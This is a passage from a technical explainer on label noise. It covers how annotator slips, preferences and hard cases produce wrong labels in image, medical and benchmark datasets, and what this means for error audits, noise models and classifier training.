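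Serious disagreement was rarer still. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) selected the images annotators disagreed on most for further study, and 886 of them, about 9% of the set, were above its entropy threshold.

Some of this concentration also reflects class. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) reports that people most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and cars with trucks. But error rates also vary within classes. The paper reports that people agreed strongly on most images but were much less certain about others, including particular boats and birds. Differences between classes cannot easily explain the most divided images. If every photograph in a class had a 10% error rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would receive 16 or more wrong votes out of 51.

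The same two-type model that fits CIFAR-10N can also roughly match CIFAR-10H's overall error rate and share of unanimous images:

| | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 18% | 5% |
| Images that people mislabel half the time | 15% | 6.5% |
| Error rate on the other images | 12% | 1.9% |
| Share of errors on the hard images | 42% | 65% |

The last three rows are illustrations, since real difficulty varies gradually and the model ignores differences between classes. CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N contain the same kinds of photograph, so the images probably do not explain the contrast. CIFAR-10H had attention checks and no time limit, while CIFAR-10N kept inaccurate workers and gave people two minutes to label ten images. Careful annotators make fewer errors on clear images, so a larger share of their errors is on hard ones.

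### The same objects in clear and murky water

All these calculations identify hard images from the labels themselves. Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026), in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, instead used photographs of five scenes, each shown in clear, moderately murky and very murky water. The scenes contained objects such as rocks, mugs and litter. They took the reference outlines from the clear images and reused them for the murky ones.

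The 104 volunteers each outlined the objects in three of the 15 images. As the water became murkier, they missed more objects, and their outlines of the objects they did find became less precise. The scenes did not change, so differences between kinds of object cannot explain this result. Murkiness also affected some objects more than others. Volunteers were more likely to find bright objects and those near the camera, so error rates differed even within one photograph.

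However, many labels differed from the reference in clear water too. Of the 79 people who saw a clear image, 12 outlined the Lego baseboard the objects stood on. One person outlined only the largest rock, and two outlined only the plastic sea creatures. These people could presumably see the other objects but had a different idea of what to include. The instructions deliberately did not list the objects, so clearer guidelines might have prevented many of these differences.

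Pooling everyone's outlines corrected most of the errors. In the clear images, the crowd found every object in all five scenes. Pooling helped less in very murky water because nearly everyone missed the same objects, especially in the upper half of the picture.

Annotators' confidence was a poor guide to the accuracy of their outlines. In clear and moderately murky water, people who were more confident in an outline tended to draw it slightly more accurately (correlation 0.26). In very murky water, there was almost no correlation (−0.01). People who had seen a clear image first did better on the murkiest images but reported less confidence than people who started with a murky one. Asking annotators to flag hard items may therefore work least well for the hardest ones.

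It may be unfair to count some of the misses as errors. If murky water completely hides a mug, annotators cannot find it in the photograph and can reasonably leave it out. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that outlines drawn in clear water may set too high a standard. The study also covers only five scenes, and outlining objects involves choices that classifying a photograph does not.

### Mammograms with a later diagnosis

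Medical records can show whether an annotator was right even when most colleagues disagreed. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which 102 radiologists examined some mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The 58 repeated mammograms all came from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years. They therefore belong to one true class, and every decision to recall one of these women for more tests counts as an error.

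The typical radiologist was right on 72% of these mammograms the first time and 68% the second. If every mammogram carried the same risk on each occasion, radiologists would change their decisions about 42% of the time:

0.72 × 0.32 + 0.28 × 0.68 = 0.42

The median radiologist changed only 21% of their decisions on a second reading. Many errors must therefore have recurred, either because some radiologists called back far more women than others or because some mammograms repeatedly looked suspicious. Litvinova and colleagues found that how often the decision changed varied much more between mammograms than between radiologists. The same was true in a second experiment, in which 13 specialists examined 300 spinal X-rays twice.

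Radiologists changed their decisions most often on mammograms that their colleagues disagreed about. Some mammograms were misread by most radiologists, and on these, a radiologist's decisions were more consistent when more colleagues made the same error. If 90% of radiologists misread an image and each reading is independent, only 18% will change their decision on a second reading, the same as for an image that 10% misread.

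Here, too, the researchers measured difficulty from the radiologists' decisions. Breast density is a separate measure of difficulty, because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. In *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography*, Payne, Hickman and colleagues (2024) used software to measure density in 49,948 women screened at one British site. Two readers had examined each mammogram, with a further review if they disagreed. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screenings, within 40 months of a normal result.

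| Breast tissue | Cancers found at screening | Cancers diagnosed later | Share of cancers diagnosed later | False alarms per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fatty | 48 | 16 | 25% | 24 |
| Some dense areas | 208 | 75 | 27% | 36 |
| Mostly dense | 113 | 76 | 40% | 46 |
| Extremely dense | 40 | 38 | 49% | 44 |

*Volumetric breast density affects performance of digital screening mammography*, a Dutch study of 111,898 examinations, found that errors were more common in dense breasts, both among women with cancer and among women without it. The share of cancers diagnosed after screening rather than at it rose from 14% in the least dense group to 39% in the densest, and false alarms rose from 11 to 24 per 1,000. A single error rate for all women with cancer, or for all women without it, would hide these differences.

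The error rate was higher for dense breasts, but many errors occurred in images of less dense breasts. In the British data, women in the two densest groups had 43% of the cancers and 56% of those diagnosed later. Extra checks for dense breasts alone would therefore not address the other 44% of later diagnoses.

A later diagnosis is also an imperfect sign that a reader made an error. Half of the British cases were found more than two years after the normal result, and some of these tumours may not have existed at the time. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* summarises studies in which radiologists re-examined the earlier images. In a Welsh study of 692 such cancers, they judged that readers had missed 18% and that 58% had not been visible at the earlier screening. In an Italian study of 130, the figures were 22% and 55%. *Radiological review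 of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* divides misses into tumours that the reader never noticed and tumours that the reader saw but did not consider suspicious enough.

The timing problem barely affects the false alarms, because those women had no cancer diagnosis before their next screening or during the 40-month follow-up. But women with dense breasts tended to be younger and so were more likely to be attending for the first time, when readers recall more people. Payne and colleagues therefore give recall rates by screening history. Among women who had been screened before, recalls rose from 2.7% in the least dense group to 5.0% in the densest. Among first-time attenders, recalls did not rise steadily with density, and were 7.0% in the least dense group and 6.8% in the densest.

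## Whether error audits find mistakes only where they look

Most datasets have no independent reference for every label, and rechecking every label by hand would cost too much. Auditors therefore usually have people recheck only the items that a model flags because it gives their labels a low probability. This misses errors on unflagged items, so an audit can make errors appear concentrated in whatever kind of item the model tends to flag.

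### How confident learning flags a label

One such method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It works like this:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with different parts until every item has a predicted probability for each category from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each category, take the items that carry its label and average their predicted probabilities for it. This average is the category's threshold.
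3. Count an item as probably belonging to a category if its predicted probability reaches that category's threshold. If it reaches several, choose the category with the highest probability.
4. For each observed label, count how many items probably belong to each category, then scale the counts up to the total number of items with that label. This gives an estimate of the number of errors.
5. Flag that many items, starting with those whose given label is least probable compared with the best alternative.

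Suppose the café's thresholds are 0.80 for "complaint" and 0.90 for "not a complaint". A review labelled "not a complaint" counts as a probable error if the model gives it a 0.85 probability of being a complaint. A review labelled "complaint" with a 0.85 probability of not being a complaint does not count, because 0.85 is below 0.90. The separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one category than another.

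The scaling in step 4 can undercount errors when there are hard cases. Suppose 1,000 reviews carry the label "not a complaint". Of these, 760 reach the threshold for that category, 40 reach the threshold for "complaint", and 200 reach neither. The method estimates 40/800 × 1,000 = 50 errors, which assumes that the 200 uncertain reviews have the same 5% error rate as the others. If they are hard cases and half their labels are wrong, there are 140 errors, but the method will flag only 50 reviews.

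Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that confident learning can find every wrong label without flagging any correct ones, but their proof assumes, among other conditions, that noise is class-conditional. Under that assumption, hard items are no more likely to be mislabelled than easy items of the same class.

### Flagged labels in ten datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where the researchers checked only a sample of the flags. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. These are some of the results:

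| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Across the ten datasets, an average of 51% of the flagged labels were confirmed as errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the average dataset. Some of the false alarms were correctly labelled but unusual pictures, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a runway seen from inside a cockpit.

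The share of flagged labels confirmed as errors also depended on who checked them. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, gave the flagged film reviews to new crowdworkers who had passed a test and faced hidden checks. Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.13 to 0.46, and the confirmed share fell from 55% to 41%. For Amazon product reviews, kappa rose from 0.01 to 0.56 and the share fell from 73% to about 51%. In the original check of the film reviews, 552 of the 725 confirmed errors were reviews on which the five workers had reached no majority, so careless votes could turn a correct label into an "error".

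### Errors among the unflagged labels

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 labels, and reviewers check those and find 300 wrong. If the reviewers stopped there, they would know of errors only among the flagged labels. Instead, they also check 200 random labels from the other 9,000 and find 4 wrong.

| | Labels | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
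| Not flagged | 9,000 | 2% (4 of 200 checked) | about 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.8% | about 480 |

The flagged labels contain about 62% of the errors, but this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four errors. The 95% confidence interval for the unflagged error rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the unflagged labels could contain between 50 and 450 errors. The flagged labels' share of all errors could therefore be between 40% and 86%.

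Northcutt and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNet. Reviewers examined 934 images that the method had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, spending about a minute on each without knowing which were flagged. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Because the method had left 89% of the images unflagged, the researchers concluded that ImageNet's error rate was closer to 20% than to the 6% found by the original audit. At these rates, the flagged images contain only about a quarter of the errors.

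This result depends on what counts as an error. In 91 of the 160 errors on unflagged images, the picture showed both the labelled object and the one the model suggested. If such pictures count as correctly labelled, the error rates fall to 28% for flagged images and 7% for unflagged ones, or about 9% overall, and the flagged images contain a third of the errors. These estimates are rough, because the reviewers looked at one flagged and one unflagged image per class, however many the method had flagged.

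### Wrong labels that look plausible

If Marta clicks "not a complaint" for "Cold soup, rude waiter, never again", a reasonably good model will flag the label. It is less likely to flag a wrong label on the review with piled-up negatives, because it may assign a fairly high probability to either answer. A model trained on Joel's labels may also learn to associate prices with complaints and repeat his mistakes instead of flagging them. Model-based audits may therefore find slips on clear items more easily than errors on hard ones or errors caused by bias.

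Chong and colleagues tested whether human errors are harder to distinguish from correct labels than artificial ones. They used tweets in which annotators had marked each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and ranked the labels by their loss, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the given label. A label with a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. The researchers then measured how far the losses of wrong labels were from those of correct ones:

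| Source of the wrong labels | Distance from correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random replacement | 5.62 |
| Random replacement with class-based error rates | 5.23 |
| Individual annotators' labels that differed from the final label | 4.02 |
| All such labels from randomly chosen annotators | 3.44 |
| The crowd's majority label where it differed from the experts' | 2.33 |

Human errors resembled correct labels more than artificial errors did, and mistakes shared by a majority were the hardest to distinguish. For the film reviews, the distance was 5.04 for random errors and 2.67 for human ones. A model had flagged all of these human errors, so errors that no model flags may look even more plausible.

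The researchers also measured how many human errors a reviewer would find by checking the labels with the highest losses first. When individual annotators' mistakes made 5% of the part-of-speech labels wrong, checking the top 5% would find 66% of the errors, and checking 10% would find 88%. When the errors came from majority votes and about 20% of the labels were wrong, checking the top 20% would find 48% of the errors, and checking 41% would find 65%. Checking 41% of the labels at random would find about 41% of the errors, so the model gave the reviewer much less of an advantage in this case. The error rates also differed, so the source of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

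Models trained on the crowd's majority labels learned some of the crowd's mistakes. They matched the majority labels 89% of the time but the experts' labels only 82% of the time.

More accurate models can reproduce more of the wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues tested image classifiers on 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which crowdworkers had agreed on a correction. NASNet-large, one of the most accurate classifiers they tested, gave the original wrong label on 20% of these pictures, while the much less accurate ResNet-18 did so on 7%. But ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, had flagged the pictures and suggested the corrections, which may have favoured ResNet-18.

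An audit may flag about the right number of examples as mislabelled but still pick the wrong ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not closely match those that people recognised.

### Error rates by subject and difficulty

Auditors who check a random sample don't have to choose where to look for errors. MMLU is a multiple-choice test for language models, with questions on 57 subjects collected from online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions per subject. More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty.

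The error rate reached 57% in virology and exceeded 20% in college chemistry and logical fallacies, but difficulty does not explain the differences well. Many of the wrong answers in virology were to relatively simple questions, such as one about the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the test's makers extracted the questions from their source. In some college chemistry questions, extraction errors had turned part of the question into option A and removed option D. Most of the econometrics questions, by contrast, were sound. A high error rate therefore need not come from difficult material, though a comparison between subjects cannot show whether the harder questions within a subject have more errors.

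Mathematics tests also provide little evidence that errors increase with difficulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined parts of 15 benchmarks, including six in mathematics that range from one-step arithmetic to high-school problems:

| Benchmark | Questions | Faulty questions | Wrong reference answers | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
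| SingleOp | 159 | 9 | 0 | 6% |
| SingleEq | 109 | 9 | 0 | 8% |
| MultiArith | 174 | 3 | 3 | 3% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 1% |

The high-school mathematics questions had the lowest error rate. The researchers inspected only questions that at least one model had missed, so they call their counts a lower bound. Harder tests should therefore have had more questions inspected, which makes the low high-school rate more striking. The figure for GSM8K is uncertain, because the paper also gives its error rate as 5%.

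In 76 of the 83 cases, the question itself was faulty. One problem describes ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in another, so no annotator could have answered it correctly. The other seven cases were wrong answers to sound questions.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts, has much higher error rates. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised and approved 1,143, and left 689 unresolved. The 73% of questions not accepted as released did not necessarily have wrong answers, because many of the revisions may have concerned wording, and some questions remained unresolved because the reviewers lacked the necessary expertise or experts disagreed.

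Smaller reviews found lower error rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions were incorrect or physically impossible. In chemistry and biology, the non-profit research lab FutureHouse judged about 29% of answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The reviews used different standards and selected questions differently, so they do not show that physics has fewer errors. The Decoder also reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. Hard questions may need more checking than this to reach the same accuracy as easy ones.

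Another explanation is how the exam's makers chose questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) cites the exam as an example of a benchmark that accepts only questions that all current models fail. A question with a wrong reference answer can easily pass this filter, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Reviewing every question in the exam cannot undo this selection.

### Audits of items that models fail

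Guo measured how much this kind of selection raises the error rate, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and labels that people had produced from scratch. Guo counted an original label as wrong if its object did not appear in the picture. The last column gives the estimated number of errors in each group, based on Guo's combined figures.

| Images | Share of all images | Error rate | Share of all errors |
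|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| Missed by one ResNet-50 | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 4% | 61% | about 21% |

The images that all 66 classifiers missed had the highest rate of labelling errors but contained only about a fifth of the errors. An audit of the images that ResNet-50 missed would still leave out over a third of the errors, because in those cases ResNet-50 had predicted the dataset's wrong label.

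A wrong label can make an easy image look hard, because every good classifier will miss a sharp photograph of a dog labelled "teapot". The 61% error rate is therefore not evidence that people mislabel hard images more often. For 71% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, at least one classifier named something that the new annotators also saw. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised.

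Human checks can offset this selection. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, but its makers then had people choose clear pictures of single objects. An annotator for Guo's study judged 10% of its labels to be wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. Two AI models that did the same check found only 4% wrong and missed most of the errors the annotator found, so using models to verify labels can also hide errors.

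Researchers often recheck labels only where models disagree with them, because this saves work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked the answer key wherever at most one model had matched it, and found two wrong answers among 73 multiple-choice questions. It would not have rechecked a wrong answer in the key if two or more models had given the same answer.

An error rate can be misleading when it comes only from items that a model failed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model must repair real software, with automatic tests to judge success. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full set if the other 362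 tasks are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier called the benchmark's overall error rate "relatively low". The two assessments are closer than they look, because the 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 struggled with.

Most of these flaws were in the automatic tests. In one task, the tests required a function with a name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions that lacked it. The software's developers had written such tests to check their own changes, not to judge every possible solution. The flaws are not annotators' label errors, although three experts had reviewed each flawed task in 2024 and failed to exclude it.

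Checking only the tasks that models fail can also catch tests that are too strict but tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because incomplete solutions pass them and nobody investigates. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, that looked for both flaws. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Engineers judged 249 of these to be broken. According to the engineers, tests that let incomplete solutions pass were the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but AI agents that reviewed the same flagged tasks put the figure at only 4.1%. The engineers did not check the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so if their judgements were right, at least 249 tasks, or 34% of the benchmark, are broken.

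## What the answer changes for noise models and training

Slips, preferences and hard cases can all contribute to wrong labels in the same dataset, and one noise model can include all three. But most datasets have too few labels to tell the three apart, and each damages a trained classifier in a different way.

### One formula for three causes

The signal detection formula already covers difficulty and preference, so it only needs a slip rate. Let xᵢ be the strength of review i, which is positive for complaints and negative for other reviews. Annotator j has a threshold τⱼ, a noise level σⱼ and a slip rate sⱼ. The chance that this annotator mislabels a complaint is

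P(wrong label) = sⱼ + (1 − sⱼ) × Φ((τⱼ − xᵢ) / σⱼ)

For other reviews, xᵢ and τⱼ swap positions. Suppose Joel's threshold is −0.5 and Marta's is 0.5, and both have a noise of 1 and a slip rate of 1%.

| Review | Strength | Joel mislabels it | Marta mislabels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear complaint | 3 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Hard complaint | 0.25 | 23% | 60% |
| Hard, not a complaint | −0.25 | 60% | 23% |
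| Clear, not a complaint | −3 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

As in the earlier examples, slips matter mainly on clear reviews and preferences mainly on hard ones.

Leaving out parts of the formula gives the simpler models:

| Left out | Resulting model |
|---|---|
| Difficulty and preference | Symmetric noise, if everyone has the same slip rate and slips favour no label |
| Differences between items of the same class | One transition matrix per annotator, as in Dawid and Skene's method |
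| Those differences and the record of who gave each label | Class-conditional noise, if the project assigns items at random |
| Preference | Instance-dependent noise, much as in GLAD |
| Slips and every level of difficulty except "obvious" and "undecidable" | The easy/hard model with a coin for each annotator |

The undecidable review in the last row has a strength of 0. Joel would call it a complaint 69% of the time and Marta 31%, and these rates reflect their individual biases.

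The formula still can't represent Joel's habit with prices, because his threshold would have to change with the content of the review. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, allow for this by treating each annotator as a separate classifier with its own learned rule. They assume that every item has one label and that the project knows who gave it. They train a model of each annotator, use it to predict how that person would have labelled everyone else's items, and combine the real and predicted labels. However, the annotators in their experiments were neural networks, so the results do not show how well the method captures people's habits.

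### What one label per item cannot show

Suppose annotators would label a certain kind of review "complaint" 70% of the time. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give two explanations that fit this figure equally well, restated here for the café:

| | Reviews of this kind that are complaints | Complaints mislabelled | Other reviews mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
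| Noisy labels | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Ambiguous reviews | 70% | 10% | 23.3% |

In the second row, the share of "complaint" labels is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233, again 0.7. Collecting more reviews with one label each would only give a more precise estimate of that 70%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) makes the same point about a single matrix for a whole dataset, where different combinations of matrix and true-label probabilities can produce the same labels, so recovering both requires a further assumption.

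Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per item are the fewest that can recover the error rates. With two categories, the three unknowns are the share of complaints and the two error rates. Two votes per review provide only two useful numbers, how often a vote is "complaint" and how often both votes are, because the second vote's overall rate repeats the first's (proof in *InstanT*, 2023). A third vote adds how often all three are "complaint".

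For example, half of a group of reviews might be complaints, with annotators giving the label "complaint" to 90% of them and to 50% of the others. Or 80% might be complaints, with annotators giving that label to 80% of them and to 30% of the others. In both cases 70% of votes are "complaint", and two votes are both "complaint" 53% of the time. Only the third vote separates the two cases:

| "Complaint" votes out of three | Half are complaints | 80% are complaints |
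|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| 0 | 6.3% | 7.5% |

The differences are small, so a project would need several hundred such reviews, each with three votes, to tell which case applied. The theorem assumes the researcher already knows these percentages exactly.

It also requires votes that carry some information about the true class. Votes on "I have never had a meal like it" carry none, because annotators see only the sentence. If 70% of them choose "complaint", they do so whatever the writer meant. The two error rates are then 30% and 70%, which add up to 1, and we can't tell from any number of votes how many of the writers were complaining.

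Three votes also do not determine which class is which. Researchers usually settle this by assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong. That assumption would give the wrong answer for a sentence that misleads 70% of its readers.

A project with one label per item can use labels from similar items. If an item and its two nearest neighbours share a true label and the same error rates, their three labels can serve as three votes on that item. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that used a trained network to measure similarity. More than 99% of items shared a true label with both neighbours when the network was trained on correct labels, and around 80% did when it was trained on noisy ones. The exceptions probably lie mostly near category boundaries, where many hard cases are.

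Another option is to group items that have the same transition matrix and use their features as additional evidence. With K classes, K features are enough if each is informative and they are independent of one another within a class. If the groups are unknown, the number needed rises to 2GK − 1, where G is the number of groups. For two classes and two groups (hard items and clear items), that means seven features instead of two.

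### Hard cases among the training data

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov asked how much unidentified hard cases can harm a classifier. They defined hard case bias as the share of easy test items that a classifier gets wrong because of hard cases in its training data.

They began with a learner that picks the straight boundary with the fewest disagreements with the labels, which theorists call minimising 0-1 loss. Imagine the reviews laid out from left to right, with complaints to the right of the true boundary. The worst case for this learner has the following layout:

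1. The hard reviews form a band some way to the right of the boundary, and annotators label them by flipping fair coins.
2. A thin strip of easy complaints lies between the boundary and the band.
3. By chance, the coin flips produce more "not a complaint" labels than "complaint" labels in the band.
4. If this surplus is larger than the number of reviews in the strip, moving the boundary past the band reduces the number of disagreements. The learner moves it and misclassifies the whole strip.

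Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 training items are hard. The surplus has a standard deviation of √1,500, or about 39, so a surplus of 77 is unlikely but possible at the usual 95% confidence level. A strip of 77 reviews is 0.9% of the 8,500 easy items, which matches the 1% that Beigman and Beigman Klebanov report. The number of easy items grows in proportion to the dataset, while the surplus grows only with its square root, so the worst case improves as the dataset grows:

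| Training items, 15% of them hard | Worst-case hard case bias |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

This improvement depends on annotators guessing without bias on hard cases. If they share a preference and label 60% of the hard reviews "not a complaint", the expected surplus of that label is 300 in a dataset of 10,000 and 30,000 in a dataset of a million. The strip could then contain 3.5% of the easy items, whatever the size of the dataset. A shared preference on hard cases is therefore more dangerous in a large dataset than unbiased guessing.

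Minimising 0-1 loss is intractable for large datasets, so practical learners use substitutes. One is the voted perceptron, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1999. It goes through the examples one at a time and shifts its boundary whenever it misclassifies one. It then classifies each new item by a vote among all the boundaries it has used.

The labels on hard reviews are fair coin flips, but their effects on this learner do not cancel out. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov put the hard reviews at the far right, beyond all the easy complaints. A hard review labelled "complaint" is already on the correct side of the boundary, so the boundary does not move. A hard review labelled "not a complaint" pulls the boundary a long way to the right. It moves back only when the learner misclassifies easy complaints, and it returns close to its true position only after the learner misclassifies one of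 the few easy complaints near that position.

To simplify the problem, they assumed that the boundary slides left and right without tilting, and they concluded that hard case bias can then stay constant however large the dataset becomes. Their proof wrongly places the boundary beyond a certain strip of easy complaints two thirds of the time. The probabilities in the proof give exactly half, which is not a majority, but halving the size of the strip fixes the error. With 15% hard cases, the narrower strip contains 3.75% of all items, the boundary lies beyond it at least two thirds of the time, and the vote misclassifies about 4.4% of the easy items.

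These are worst cases. Reviews that people find hard can lie far from the boundary because their position depends on the features the software uses. For example, a program that counts positive and negative words could place a sentence with stacked negatives far out on one side.

### Hard cases in a real dataset

In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) looked for hard case bias in real annotations. Students read ten texts and labelled each word, when it first appeared, "old" if it was related in meaning to an earlier word and "new" if it wasn't. The researchers kept the labels of 20 students, whose kappa was only 0.45. They called a word easy if at least 17 students agreed on "old" or at least 18 on "new", hard if the majority was smaller but at least 12, and very hard if the split was closer.

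They trained a linear classifier on different parts of the data and tested it on other words, repeating this for 25 random divisions. Its two features were whether words occurred in similar contexts in newspaper articles and whether a dictionary-like database connected their meanings.

| Training data | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy words | 78.1% | 64.3% |
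| Easy and hard words | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard words | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Hard words | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding the hard words lowered the classifier's score on easy words by 1.7 percentage points, even though it had more training data, and raised its score on hard words by 1.1 points. Both differences were statistically significant. A classifier trained only on hard words learned almost nothing, and in 24 of the 25 runs it labelled every word "new". The figures of about 62% are therefore close to what it would score without using the words as input, and none of the classifiers did much better than that on hard words.

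The hard words did damage because they differed systematically from easy words with the same label. For example, the database linked "deck" to "buy" through slang for drugs and bribery, while most students considered "deck" new. After training on such words, the classifier relied less on the database and missed easy connections such as "stall" and "market". The share of easy "old" words that it found fell from 53% to 42%. Coin-flip labels did not cause this damage. The hard words had majorities of about 70%, and adding the very hard words, which the researchers labelled by coin flip, made no significant difference. Unlike in the worst case, the hard words lay both near the boundary and far from it.

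Better features might have prevented this, and the study covers only one subjective task and one simple classifier. But it shows that hard-case bias can occur without an adversarial layout and can affect mainly one class.

### Training on human and simulated errors

CIFAR-10N lets researchers measure how much accuracy a modern image classifier loses when labelling errors depend on the item. Wei and colleagues trained networks on the human labels and on labels with simulated class-conditional errors that had the same transition matrix, so the two sets differed only in which images had the wrong labels. A network trained in the standard way on correct labels was 92.9% accurate.

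| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with simulated errors | Accuracy with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three votes | 9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| First of the three votes | 17% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Noisiest set | 40% | 86.7% | 77.7% |

On the noisiest set, wrong labels reduce performance by 15.2 points, of which 6.2 come from the number of errors and 9.0 from their placement. With majority votes, placement accounts for about 4.4 of the 5.2 points lost. This fits the earlier finding that voting removes errors from clear items and leaves them on hard ones.

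An ordinary project would not produce the noisiest set, because Wei and colleagues created it by choosing a wrong label for every image that had received one, which requires knowing the right answer. Even with the more realistic first-vote labels, the placement of errors causes a loss of 6.0 points.

They also found that networks memorised wrong human labels more easily than simulated ones, and suggested that people tend to mislabel misleading images. A dark photograph of a deer that looks like a horse may resemble other pictures labelled "horse", so a network can learn the error as part of a pattern. Preferences that annotators share could have the same effect if they depend on visible features.

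The choice of training method matters even more. DivideMix trains two networks and uses each example's loss to estimate whether its label is wrong. It replaces the suspect labels with the networks' own predictions. Trained on the noisiest human labels, it reached 92.6% accuracy, only 0.3 points below its result with simulated errors. ELR, which discourages networks from memorising wrong labels, did 1.6 points better with human errors than with simulated ones. A method that corrects the loss with an estimated transition matrix reached only 79.8% on the noisiest set, 2 points more than standard training.

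DivideMix also blends training images, which helps even when labels are correct, so its advantage does not come only from handling errors. The accuracy lost because of where human errors fall was much smaller on CIFAR-100N, at 1.2 points for standard training, and several other methods did slightly better there with human errors. The 9-point gap is therefore not a general estimate of what class-conditional models leave out.

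### Simulated errors and the human evidence behind them

Human labels with known errors are scarce, so researchers often test training methods on simulated instance-dependent noise. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained a varied set of models on half of a dataset and used them to label the other half. The errors fall on items that are hard for these models, which are not necessarily the ones that are hard for people.

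The researchers checked the resemblance by comparing the models' labels with the human votes in CIFAR-10H. They used a distance that runs from 0 for identical vote proportions to 1 for no overlap. People made too few errors for a direct comparison, so the researchers increased the share of wrong human votes to match the models' share of wrong labels.

| Simulated errors | Distance from human votes, 13% wrong | Distance from human votes, 52% wrong |
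|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.207 | 0.787 |
| Class-conditional flips | 0.196 | 0.766 |
| Trained models | 0.180 | 0.742 |

The models came closest to the human votes, but they were only slightly closer than class-conditional flips, and at the higher rate all three were far from the human votes. The class-conditional flips may have been at a disadvantage because they used the models' confusion rates instead of people's.

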